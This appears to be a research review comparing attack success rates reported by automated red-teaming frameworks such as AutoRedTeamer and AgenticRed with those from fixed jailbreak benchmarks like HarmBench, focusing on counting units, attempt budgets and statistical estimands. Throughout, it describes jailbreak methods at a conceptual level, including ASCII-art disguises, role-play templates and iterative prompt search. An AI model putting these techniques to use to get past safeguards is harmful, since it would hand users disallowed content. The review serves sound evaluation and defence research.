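# Comparing attack success rates from automated red-teaming frameworks with manually built jailbreak benchmarks

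## What the two kinds of success rate measure

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for a phishing email or instructions for a weapon. Red teaming is the practice of attacking a model to find out where those refusals fail, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past them. Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tests in which the model produced what its safeguards should have prevented. Some researchers have a program generate the attacks during the test, while others use a collection of jailbreaks that people wrote or gathered beforehand. Both results are called ASR, but they can differ greatly.

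Published ASRs for GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, differ by more than ninety points. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 100 per cent. It uses an autonomous red-teaming framework, which creates, tries and revises attacks without a person choosing each one. A language model writes the code of the attacking systems, and the framework keeps the versions that do best. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports results from a test that inserts known jailbreaks into requests for disallowed content. In that test, 97.6 per cent of the Instant version's responses and 96.7 per cent of the Thinking version's did not break OpenAI's policies, which is equivalent to ASRs of 2.4 and 3.3 per cent. *AgenticRed* gives the model's name only as "GPT-5.1", so the two tests may not have used quite the same version, but this is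 unlikely to explain the gap.

Automated attacks can have success rates far below 100 per cent. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers both kinds of attack on three recent Anthropic models. Static templates succeeded in at most 0.2 per cent of roughly 50,000 attempts per model. A tree search, in which an attacking model explores many branching lines of attack, succeeded on 5.0 per cent of the harmful requests for Fable 5, 8.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 8.8 per cent for Fable 5.1. As with GPT-5.1, invented attacks succeeded more often than stored ones.

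### The parts of a test

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a jailbreak test in terms that fit most of the literature. The target is the model or system under attack, together with its system prompt, sampling settings and maximum response length. Changing any of these makes a different target. A goal is one harmful request that the tester wants the target to fulfil. An attack is a way of rewording or surrounding the goal to get the target to comply, for instance by adding a suffix or translating the request. Sending the goal unaltered also counts as an attack and serves as the baseline. The judge is the person, rule or model that scores the response as 1 for success or 0 for failure.

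With *n* goals *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, an attack *a*, a target *T* and a judge *J*, the basic formula is

ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*T*(*a*(*g*ᵢ)), *g*ᵢ)

The formula reads from the inside out. The attack turns the goal into a prompt, the target answers the prompt, and the judge compares the answer with the original goal. The sum counts the successes, and dividing by *n* gives the success rate. Yuan and colleagues use the same expression, written as an average over goals drawn from a dataset.

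The formula is for tests that collect one answer per goal. Most tests collect more, so the tester has to decide what to count. Suppose a tester puts each of ten goals into each of four jailbreak templates, which yields 40 attack prompts. The tester sends each prompt five times, because a model that samples its words can refuse once and comply the next time. Of these 200 attempts, 20 succeed. The successes come from eight of the 40 prompts, and those eight prompts cover six of the ten goals.

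| What the tester counts | Successes | Total | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Stored attack prompts that worked at least once | 8 | 40 | 20% |
| Goals achieved at least once | 6 | 10 | 60% |

The target is the same in every row, but a reader who sees "10 per cent" in one paper and "60 per cent" in another could easily conclude that the papers tested different models or that one used a stronger attack.

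Published work differs on whether the attack success rate (ASR) counts attempts or goals. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines it as the proportion of jailbroken responses among all inputs, which is a count by attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the name is misleading because the rates in jailbreak papers generally give the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Sometimes the unit changes within a single study. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) define the ASR as successful queries divided by total queries, but for one of their 17 methods they collect 50 responses to each question and count the question as a success if any response succeeds.

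The success rate also depends on whether the denominator includes attempts that the target did not answer. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0 per cent of the tree-search attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1 per cent. Among the attempts that drew an answer, the attack succeeded at nearly equal rates, 10.1 and 9.7 per cent, so most of the apparent difference between the two models came from how often they answered. Unanswered attempts count as successful defences if the aim is to measure what an attacker can obtain, but they should be excluded if the aim is to study how the model behaves when it does answer.

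### Lists of requests

"Jailbreak benchmark" can mean either a request list, which contains goals but no attacks, or a fixed attack set, which contains finished attack prompts or templates with a slot for the goal and does not change with the target. The best-known benchmarks, AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, are mainly used as request lists, and people wrote rather less of their content than the phrase "manually built" suggests.

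AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper on suffixes that a computer search finds and appends to a request. It contains 500 harmful strings, which the target must reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions the target should refuse. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand, then repeatedly showed an uncensored language model five of these examples and had it produce ten more. This method left a good deal of repetition. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the dataset's 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that works on that topic can score 24 times. The AdvBench paper also has an early example of the counting problem. On GPT-4, the best single suffix succeeded on 34.5 per cent of 388 behaviours, but the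 rate was 46.9 per cent when success on a behaviour meant that any of the suffixes worked.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated red teaming, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the methods. The length at which the tester cut off the target's answer, which earlier papers had not reported, could change the ASR by up to 30 per cent under the word-matching judges then in use. HarmBench therefore fixed the answer length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), had the targets always pick the likeliest next token, and supplied one common set of goals and common judges. It also split the goals into 100 for developing attacks and 410 for the final test, then tested 18 attack methods against 33 models under these conditions. This made the methods far easier to compare, though a common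 judge can still make more mistakes on one model than on another.

HarmBench contains 510 goals. The researchers wrote them by hand, guided by GPT-4's summary of four AI companies' usage policies. Two hundred are plain requests in the style of AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context, and 110 come with an image. The researchers tried to leave out requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, and they wanted a good share of goals for which a model would be more useful than a search engine. In a small check, one of them sampled 20 requests per dataset and spent ten minutes searching the web for an answer to each. The searches answered half of the sampled AdvBench requests and none of the sampled HarmBench requests that come with context.

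*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 goals in ten categories. Of these, 55 per cent were new, 18 per cent came from AdvBench and 27 per cent came from HarmBench and a related competition. It also includes 100 harmless requests on matching topics, to detect models and defences that score well simply by refusing anything that touches on a sensitive topic.

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT after noticing that many papers claimed success rates near 100 per cent for jailbreaks whose output was often vague or incoherent. Of its 313 questions, 221 were new, some hand-written and some machine-generated; 35 came from a collection published with the "Do Anything Now" family of jailbreaks, 25 from AdvBench, and the rest from five smaller sources. When they screened the older lists, they dropped near-duplicates, questions too vague to grade, and questions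 that any of nine well-known models readily answered. This last filter pushes the baseline ASR, measured without any attack, towards zero. By contrast, Chu and colleagues used 160 questions of their own, on which Meta's Llama 3 had a baseline ASR of 39 per cent.

Autonomous frameworks often take their goals from such lists. Yuan and colleagues drew theirs from HarmBench's 200 plain requests. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which describes a framework that uses a memory of earlier results to select attacks, reports a success rate of 82 per cent on HarmBench against Llama-3.1-70B. In a result like this, people wrote the requests and the program supplied the attacks, so a claim that a framework "beat a manually built benchmark" may mean only that it found ways to get a hand-written list of requests answered.

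### Stored attacks

Most people who contrast automated with manual red teaming have a fixed attack set in mind for the manual side. Such a set is usually built from jailbreak templates that circulate online, each consisting of role-play or pretended rules with a gap for the request. For their human-jailbreak baseline, Mazeika and colleagues took templates that Shen and colleagues had collected from the internet in 2023 and inserted each HarmBench goal as the user's request. Nobody adjusted the wording to the goal or the target, or tried again after a refusal. The baseline therefore measures how well old, public jailbreaks still work, which is much narrower than what a skilled person could achieve in an afternoon with the model.

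On GPT-4 Turbo these templates had an ASR of 2.6 per cent. On the plain requests alone their ASR was 1.5 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for simply asking, so the templates seem to have made the model more likely to refuse. A method called TAP-Transfer reached 58.5 per cent on the full set of text goals. It searched for prompts using GPT-4, a closely related model, and the resulting prompts were then replayed on the other models. Both sets of prompts were therefore fixed at the time of testing, so the gap does not show the advantage of an attack that adapts to its target. The difference was that the templates were generic and already in circulation, while a program had developed TAP-Transfer's prompts for each goal.

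Human-written templates can also do well, depending on the target model. Chu and colleagues tested the three most popular entries on a jailbreak-sharing website. All three scored between 0 and 2 per cent on Llama 3, where the best automated method reached 88 per cent. But one of them, a role-play template called AIM, scored 99 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 100 per cent on DeepSeek-V3. The automated method that did best on Llama 3 starts its search from a human-written template, as do several other automated methods, so some of the success listed as automated in the tables builds on human work.

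Other fixed sets contain material other than templates. Souly and colleagues mention a collection of 38,961 whole conversations between crowd workers and language models, which Ganguli and colleagues published in 2022. Besides its list of goals, JailbreakBench has a growing repository of attack prompts and the responses to them, and many of those prompts came from automated methods. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack other models by playing against them. OpenAI researchers also saved attacks from its training and replayed them on models that had not taken part, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. A fixed set therefore need not be human-written, and a low success rate from an old set of templates is evidence about the templates' age and fit as much as about their human authorship.

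### What people want to compare

Researchers and developers usually use an ASR to answer a question. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that they can use two rates this way only if the rates estimate comparable quantities.

To compare the strength of two attacks, a tester has to change the attack and keep the target, goals, judge and counting method the same. The two figures for GPT-5.1 meet almost none of these conditions. To compare the safety of two models, the tester changes only the target, and a fixed set of jailbreaks is convenient for this. On OpenAI's test, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant had an ASR of 31.7 per cent, and GPT-5.1 Instant had 2.4 per cent. That is a large improvement against the known jailbreaks in the set, but it doesn't measure how the newer model fares against an attacker who writes new ones. The absolute rates also need careful interpretation, since OpenAI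 warns that it made its disallowed-content tests difficult on purpose and that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

Stored attacks make it harder to establish whether a defence helped. Chu and colleagues found that a detector called PromptGuard cut one leading automated attack's success rate to zero. But an attacker who knows about the detector can look for prompts that evade it, so Chao and colleagues treat attacks carried over from an undefended model as giving only a lower bound on what the worst attack could do.

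Deciding whether automation can replace manual red teaming requires comparing the attacks that people and programs found, not only how often they succeeded. Srivastava and colleagues argue for automation because human red teaming is slow, expensive and hard to repeat at scale. But a success rate can reach 100 per cent through one trick that works for every goal, and it contains no information about the kinds of attack that neither people nor programs tried. *GPT-Red* acknowledges that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that its model does not consider.

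## How autonomous frameworks arrive at their reported rates

AutoRedTeamer's success rate of 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-70B is an average over 240 HarmBench goals. For each goal, language models picked attacks, rewrote prompts, read the target's answers and tried again. Most autonomous frameworks go through similar stages, and their developers' choices at every stage can change the final rate even when the target stays the same.

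### One run, from goal to rate

AutoRedTeamer has a library of attacks in place before it tests the target on any goal. Its developers started the library with four entries: ArtPrompt, which disguises sensitive words as pictures made of text characters; a collection of human-written jailbreaks; a single, stronger jailbreak prompt by an expert known as Pliny the Prompter; and PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt based on the target's answers. *AutoRedTeamer* classes all four as "human-based", although PAIR is itself an automated method.

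A language-model agent then enlarges the library. It searches for jailbreaking papers from the past year, scores them for novelty and reported success, and writes code for the promising attacks and some new combinations of ideas. It tests each new attack on part of HarmBench, admits those that succeed more than 30 per cent of the time, and revises the rest. The main text lists eight additions but the appendix lists thirteen, so it is unclear how many attacks the evaluation could draw on.

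This admission test can raise the final rate because it keeps attacks that already work on the benchmark used for scoring. In the published pseudocode, the test also runs against the same target. AutoRedTeamer specifies only "a subset of HarmBench" for the test and does not say whether that subset was limited to HarmBench's development goals, so some validation goals may also be among the 240. The effect is probably modest because the threshold is only 30 per cent.

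Once the library is ready, a model called the strategy designer reads each goal, the attacks that have already failed on it, and the past success rates of attack combinations. It then picks one more attack to apply on top of the earlier ones. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge scores the answer. If the attack fails, the strategy designer picks again. Each goal therefore gets several attempts and counts as a success if any of them works.

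The paper reports the result with the basic ASR formula, which scores only the prompt on which the search stopped. If the search stops at its first success, the failures before it are not counted, so the rate depends heavily on the attempt budget, the number of target responses an attack may obtain for one goal. The formula nevertheless makes the result look like a one-shot rate, which is the share of goals achieved with a single response each.

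Stopping early also gives the judge's mistakes more weight. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2 per cent of harmless answers as harmful. If the target gives ten harmless answers to a goal, the chance that the judge marks at least one as harmful is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, and the framework would then stop and record a success. In the HarmBench runs, GPT-4o judged the answers using HarmBench's own evaluation prompt.

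AutoRedTeamer uses results from earlier goals to choose attacks for later ones. It stores which attacks worked on which goals, looks up similar cases when a new goal arrives, and keeps a running success rate for every attack and combination. On the first tenth of the goals, it mostly explores different attacks. By the last tenth, it has shifted towards attacks that use few resources and have done well, including Pliny's prompt. The final rate thus combines results from early exploration and later use of what the framework learned, so a longer list of goals, or a memory carried over from an earlier session, would probably raise it.

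The researchers measured the value of the memory on GPT-4o, where the full framework had an ASR of 69 per cent. Without the memory the rate was 43 per cent, and with attacks picked at random it was 12 per cent. Pliny's prompt alone reached 37 per cent on the same model, three times the rate of random selection from a library that included it. A large pool of attacks and repeated attempts are therefore not enough to produce a high rate. Combining transformations may even spoil an attack that would have worked alone.

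When AutoRedTeamer writes its own test cases from broad risk categories, as it does in a comparison with the human-curated AIR-Bench, it varies the cases that fail and replaces those that keep failing with new ones modelled on the successes. Suppose it starts with 100 cases and 60 succeed. If it replaces the other 40 and 24 of the replacements succeed, the final set has 84 successes out of 100, although the framework has tried 140 cases and succeeded on 60 per cent of them. This feature could have inflated the HarmBench rate far more, but the researchers switched it off for that benchmark, so the goals stayed fixed and every failure remained in the denominator.

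### What AutoRedTeamer's HarmBench results compare

The researchers ran AutoRedTeamer and seven other attacks on four models from 2023 and 2024. They counted every language-model call used to create and refine a test. This count includes calls to the attacking models, so it differs from the attempt budget. The last two columns give these counts for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Calls per test | Calls beforehand |
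|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% | 14 | 82 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% | 8 | 60,000 |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% | 762 | – |
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% | 26 | – |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% | 16% | 71% | 0% | 4 | 6,000 |
| Pliny's prompt (fixed) | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% | – | – |
| ArtPrompt (fixed) | 32% | 39% | 63% | 1% | – | – |
| FewShot (fixed) | 42% | 3% | 38% | 0% | – | – |

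The paper credits AutoRedTeamer with a higher ASR on all four models, but AutoDAN-Turbo beat it on GPT-4o and tied with it on Mixtral. The abstract reports "20% higher" success on Llama-3.1-70B with 46 per cent less computation. The 46 per cent figure matches the drop from PAIR's 26 calls to AutoRedTeamer's 14. On the same model, AutoRedTeamer's ASR was 15 percentage points (22 per cent) higher than that of AutoDAN-Turbo, its strongest rival there, but AutoDAN-Turbo needed fewer calls during the test itself. *AutoRedTeamer* later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with both of the abstract's figures unchanged.

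Pliny's prompt is the most relevant row for a comparison with manual work. A person wrote it once, and nobody adapted it to the goals or the targets, yet it beat PAIR and TAP on three of the four models. AutoRedTeamer outperformed it on all four, with success rates of 82 per cent against 63 on Llama-3.1-70B and 28 against 14 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But AutoRedTeamer's library includes Pliny's prompt, so the 19-point gap on Llama reflects what the framework gained by having other attacks to combine with the prompt or to try when it failed, rather than the difference between automated and manual attacks.

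An experiment that varied the attack library helps show where that gain came from. On Llama-3.1-70B, AutoRedTeamer reached 75 per cent with only the four starting attacks, 78 per cent with only the attacks its agent proposed, and 82 per cent with both. (The accompanying text gives 86 per cent for the full library, which disagrees with both tables.) Going from Pliny's prompt alone to the four starting attacks therefore added 12 points, and the agent's attacks added another seven.

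The 78 per cent rate is the best evidence for automation here, since that version of the framework beat Pliny's prompt by 15 points without access to it. But the agent's individual attacks were not stronger than the prompt. The three with separately reported rates succeeded 48, 42 and 31 per cent of the time. The framework reached 78 per cent by combining attacks and retrying after failures, while the fixed prompt was tried only once. At least two of the three attacks also use techniques that people had already published.

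The researchers also took the ten best combinations from the framework's memory and tested each one alone on HarmBench. The best pair, Pliny's prompt with ArtPrompt, succeeded on 83 per cent of goals, about the same as the whole adaptive system. Because they picked it as the best of ten on the same benchmark, its rate on fresh goals would probably be somewhat lower. Still, the result suggests that much of AutoRedTeamer's success on this model came from finding one good combination of two human-designed attacks, which anyone could now reuse as a fixed attack.

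Small differences in these results mean little. With 240 goals, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way for a rate near 80 per cent, and the gap between 75 and 78 per cent is about seven goals. The paper also gives three different rates (32, 39 and 40 per cent) for ArtPrompt on Llama-3.1-70B.

### Selecting attacks by their success rate

AutoRedTeamer searches for a good attack on each goal, while AgenticRed searches for a program that attacks well. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 an archive of two hand-designed attacking systems and their scores and asked it to write new ones. In each of ten generations, GPT-5 wrote three candidates. Each candidate attacked 16 goals, and the one with the highest ASR then attacked 50 goals and joined the archive with its score.

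Choosing the best of several noisy scores produces a figure that is too high. If all three candidates had a true success rate of 80 per cent, the best score over 16 goals would average about 88 per cent. To address this, Yuan and colleagues rescored the winner on the larger set, then tested the best system of the whole run on HarmBench goals not used in the search. They ran that final test with three random seeds and reported the median. The systems reached 96 per cent on Llama-2-7B and 98 per cent on Llama-3-8B, so lucky scores on a few goals cannot explain much of their success.

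The search inside each test matters more. Yuan and colleagues gave the evolved programs functions for querying the target and the judge, so a program can try a prompt, check the judge's score, revise the prompt and return it once it succeeds. They set the target to always choose its most likely next word, which makes a successful answer repeatable. The final check therefore mostly confirms a success the program has already found. As with AutoRedTeamer, the rate covers every attempt the program made.

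Systems with similar success rates can need very different numbers of queries. Two of the evolved systems attacked the same held-out commercial models, meaning models that nobody used while developing the attacks. On GPT-5.1, the first system reached 100 per cent with 94 queries per success, and the second reached 70 per cent with 52. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the first succeeded on 48 per cent of goals and the second on 44 per cent, but the first needed 736 queries per success, about fourteen times the second's 53. The main results table lists the first system's rates for both models beside rival methods' rates copied from another paper, without the query counts.

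The "100 per cent" also comes from a limited number of goals. AgenticRed's rates on commercial models are all even numbers, as a test on 50 goals would produce. Fifty successes out of 50 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 94 per cent.

People also contributed to this process. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two hand-designed systems from the archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation. In an earlier version of the method, the generated programs could not query the target or the judge, and none succeeded on more than 2 per cent of goals on Llama-2-7B. That version used the much weaker GPT-3.5 to write the programs, so the missing feedback may not be the only reason for the low success rates.

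*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves a short document of advice for the attacking program, which itself stays unchanged. The attacker, GPT-4o mini, has seven jailbreak tools. At each step it either applies a tool to the prompt or sends the prompt to the target, and it stops at the first success or after 20 steps. The targets are AI agents that can use tools and change files, running in the coding products Claude Code and Codex. After a round of attacks on training cases, a stronger model rewrites the advice, and the new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a separate validation set. The final result comes from a third set.

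This split into three sets guards against overfitting, but it works less well when the validation set is small. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, the validation set had 20 cases and the test set had 148. Scores were averages of the graders' marks for each case, not counts of successes. Against the model MiniMax-M2.5, the fourth rewrite raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1 per cent, while the test score fell from 28.8 to 20.8. Zhang and colleagues followed their rule and reported the lower test score. If they had chosen the version by its test score, the published result would have been eight points higher.

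They also report the average number of tool calls beside each success rate, which few papers in this field do. On Agent Security Bench, another benchmark for agents, the attacker without any advice succeeded on 77.5 per cent of cases against MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code and used 3.0 tool calls per case. With the evolved advice, it succeeded on 93.2 per cent and used 1.8, so the higher rate came from better choices rather than more tool use. Tool calls are a rough measure of effort, though, because some tools run a long optimisation on a separate model before they return a prompt, and sending a prompt to the target does not count as a call.

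The same experiments show why an automated rate needs a baseline. On Agent Security Bench, the evolved attacker reached 100 per cent against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex, but sending the original request once, with no jailbreak, already succeeded in 97.1 per cent of cases. Against MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code, the attacker's final rate was lower, but it added about 21 points to a baseline of 72.5 per cent.

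### Effort spent before the test

AutoRedTeamer's results count the calls made during each test separately from those made in advance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built *AutoDAN-Turbo* to discover jailbreak strategies automatically because existing ones were still designed by hand. AutoRedTeamer reports that this discovery took about 60,000 calls before the test, after which AutoDAN-Turbo needed only eight calls per goal on Llama-3.1-70B. AutoRedTeamer needed 14 per goal and 82 in advance.

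Whether AutoDAN-Turbo or AutoRedTeamer uses fewer calls per goal depends on how many goals share the advance work. AutoDAN-Turbo's 60,000 advance calls come to 250 per goal across the 240 HarmBench goals, which brings its total to 258 per goal. AutoRedTeamer's total is just over 14. If someone reused the same strategies on about 10,000 goals, the two methods would use the same number of calls per goal, and beyond that AutoDAN-Turbo would use fewer. TAP, which searches a tree of rewritten prompts, does no work in advance but uses 762 calls per goal, more than either method uses on HarmBench.

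AutoRedTeamer's count of 82 calls leaves out most of the work that went into its attacks. It starts from a library that contains Pliny's prompt and three published methods, and its agent takes further ideas from other people's papers, but the count excludes the hours and queries that went into that earlier work. AutoDAN-Turbo uses its 60,000 calls to discover strategies, whereas AutoRedTeamer takes most of its strategies from elsewhere. With only 82 calls, validation was probably brief too. Even if the agent used all of them to test its eight new attacks, each would get about ten, and an attack could then pass the 30 per cent threshold with four successes.

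The other two frameworks also do considerable work in advance. In each generation, an AgenticRed run scores three candidates on 16 goals each and one candidate on 50. That adds up to 980 searches over ten generations, and each search can take many queries. RedEvoAgent tries each of its seven tools on every training case before it writes any advice. On Agent Security Bench, which has 80 training cases, this takes 560 tests, and the averages of one to three tool calls per case do not include them.

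Reports of manual attacks also leave out the effort of developing them. The dashes beside Pliny's prompt mean that replaying it took no search, and nobody recorded how many attempts its writer needed. Calls per test therefore measure how much querying it takes to use a finished attack, whether a person or a program made it. To compare the effort of finding attacks, researchers would need to know the development effort for both manual and automated ones.

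The number of calls also doesn't reliably indicate how long a test takes. AutoRedTeamer used about half as many calls as PAIR on Llama-3.1-70B, but the whole test took 4 hours and 25 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 36 minutes for PAIR.

### What counts as a success

A framework can run a reasonable search and still publish a rate that is hard to interpret. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, present an agent from their security company, Dreadnode, that plans and runs attacks from plain-English instructions. In about three hours it tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 68 goals, using three multi-step attack methods and up to five ways of presenting each request. The headline result is an attack success rate of 85 per cent over 674 attacks, but the same results table lists 401 full jailbreaks (59.5 per cent), 20 cases of partial compliance and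 253 refusals.

The paper gives no formula for the 85 per cent, but the rate seems to count 152 refusals as successes. The judge scores each attack from 0 to 1, and the results include 573 "findings", sorted by severity. Dividing 573 by the 674 attacks gives 85.0 per cent. Of these findings, 421 are rated medium or higher, exactly the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. The other 152 are of low severity, with scores between 0.3 and 0.5, and can only come from the 253 attacks that the table lists as refusals.

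| What counts as a success | Successes | Share of 674 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding (score of 0.3 or more) | 573 | 85.0% |
| Full or partial jailbreak | 421 | 62.5% |
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Finding of critical severity | 232 | 34.4% |

Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge, so even the figure of 401 depends on how the model scored its own attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can overstate severity, and their software lets a person reclassify a finding and then recalculates the totals.

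The paper changes its unit elsewhere. It describes 34.4 per cent of findings as critical, but that figure is critical findings as a share of attacks. The 232 critical findings are 40.5 per cent of the 573 findings. The success rates by attack method are 100, 100 and 96 per cent, and no weighted average of these can be as low as the overall rate of 85 per cent, so they must be based on a different count of successes or tests.

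The success rate could also be calculated per trial or per goal. The 674 attacks involved 7,727 trials, or individual attempts, so there was one fully jailbroken attack for every 19 trials. AutoRedTeamer and AgenticRed calculate their rates per goal. Here, each goal had about ten attacks on average. If the attacks were spread evenly, the 401 full jailbreaks cover at least 41 of the 68 goals and possibly all of them, so the share of goals achieved could be anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent.

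## When two rates estimate the same quantity

Dreadnode's test of Llama 4 Scout shows that one set of attacks can produce several success rates, each correctly counted. A reader needs to know which quantity each rate estimates before comparing any of them with a rate from another test. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft address this problem in a NeurIPS 2025 position paper. They draw on inferential statistics and on measurement theory, the part of social science that studies how to turn a loose concept such as democracy or safety into a meaningful number.

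### An analogy from medicine

Suppose a trial randomly assigns patients to a standard treatment or a new one, and after three years 40 per cent of the first group and 65 per cent of the second are still alive. These figures are enough to describe the patients in the trial. Expecting the same result in other patients requires an inference, and calling the new treatment better also requires an evaluation, since survival leaves out side effects and cost. Chouldechova and colleagues give the same two numbers to a pair of jailbreak methods. Calling one method the stronger attack likewise requires an inference beyond the experiment and a judgement about what makes an attack stronger.

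Statisticians call the quantity in the wider population the estimand, and the observed rate is an estimate of it. Suppose the researchers had measured survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the standard one. More patients are alive after two years than after three under any treatment, so the comparison would favor the new one. Enrolling more patients would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference. Medical researchers are unlikely to make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak papers often make an equivalent one.

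They set two conditions for a sound comparison. Conceptual coherence requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing, such as survival after three years in both cases. Measurement validity requires each rate to measure its own quantity accurately. A comparison of two best-of-50 rates can meet the first condition but fail the second if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses.

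### The two estimands written out

Three things define an estimand in this framework. The success criterion, *s*, specifies what counts as undesirable behaviour; one example is an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a written policy. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the tester cares about. The conditions cover the attacker's resources and access, including whether the attacker can develop attacks on the target itself. In a test, the judge stands in for the success criterion and the request list for the goal distribution. A criterion can be precise without being useful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'", which is perfectly precise but has nothing to do with safety.

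For a fixed attack set *A*, with one response to each stored prompt, the estimand is

α(fixed) = Pr[ *s*(*T*(*a*(*g*)), *g*) = 1 ], with *g* from goal distribution *D*₁ and *a* from *A*

This is the chance that a randomly chosen stored attack, applied to a randomly chosen goal, really succeeds against target *T*. For a framework that searches separately for each goal, it is

α(search) = Pr[ *s*(*T*(*a*ₖ(*g*)), *g*) = 1 for at least one *k* ≤ *K* ], with *g* from goal distribution *D*₂

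The framework chooses each attack *a*ₖ based on the target's answers to earlier attacks, and *K* is the attempt budget. The two expressions can differ in six places.

| Term | Fixed attack set | Search for each goal | Can a tester match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Often the developer's policy | Often a benchmark's definition of harm | Yes |
| Goals | Requests stored with the attacks | Usually a public request list | Yes |
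| Target | Version and settings chosen by the developer | Version and settings chosen by the framework's authors | Yes |
| Attack | Finished beforehand, the same for every target | Revised for this goal and this target | No, this is the difference under study |
| Responses per goal | One per stored prompt | Up to *K* | Yes |
| Counting rule | Share of prompts that work | Share of goals achieved at least once | Yes |

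OpenAI's and AgenticRed's rates for GPT-5.1 differ in all six rows, unless the two teams tested the same version with the same settings.

A tester with a fixed set of attacks can estimate different quantities: the average success rate across the attacks, the rate of the best single attack, or the share of goals that at least one attack achieves. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) calculated all three for nine variants of PAIR on Mistral-7B, using 100 HarmBench goals. The variants succeeded on an average of 39.7 per cent of goals, the best variant succeeded on 69 per cent, and at least one variant succeeded on 88 per cent. PAIR is an automated method, but the same choice arises with nine templates from a website.

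The unit can also be unclear in a developer's own report. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, discussed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not say how many of those were worse than the refusal. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt, 1.2 per cent, but not the rate per response.

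Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If a developer has unknowingly trained a new model on a benchmark, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in the new model as in the old one. Published jailbreaks can also end up in training data, because they circulate online, where developers collect it. Conversely, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French to measure the same concept in both languages. A fixed benchmark and an automated search could therefore estimate the same quantity, such as how many of a company's prohibited requests an attacker with 50 attempts could get answered.

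Two rates that estimate different quantities can still support a conclusion when the difference favors the method that scored lower. In AutoRedTeamer's experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pliny's fixed prompt beat PAIR with one try per goal, while PAIR had more. Extra attempts can only have helped PAIR, so the finding that the fixed prompt did better on those goals is safer than if both methods had had the same number of attempts. This reasoning doesn't apply to most published comparisons, where the method with the higher rate usually also had more attempts.

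### What repeated attempts do to a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the target model's sampling settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the paper reported an ASR of 89 per cent for this attack and 31 per cent for GCG, the suffix search introduced with AdvBench. GCG's rate was based on one response per goal, generated using the final suffix from the search. Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The paper therefore compared something close to a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate.

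A short derivation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a given goal. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *K* fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times, so

Pr(at least one success in *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the same attack produces at least one success about 60 per cent of the time in 90 attempts and about 98 per cent of the time in 392. The gap between 89 and 31 per cent therefore cannot establish that Generation Exploitation is the stronger attack. Chouldechova and colleagues followed this argument with resampling experiments on the same family of models.

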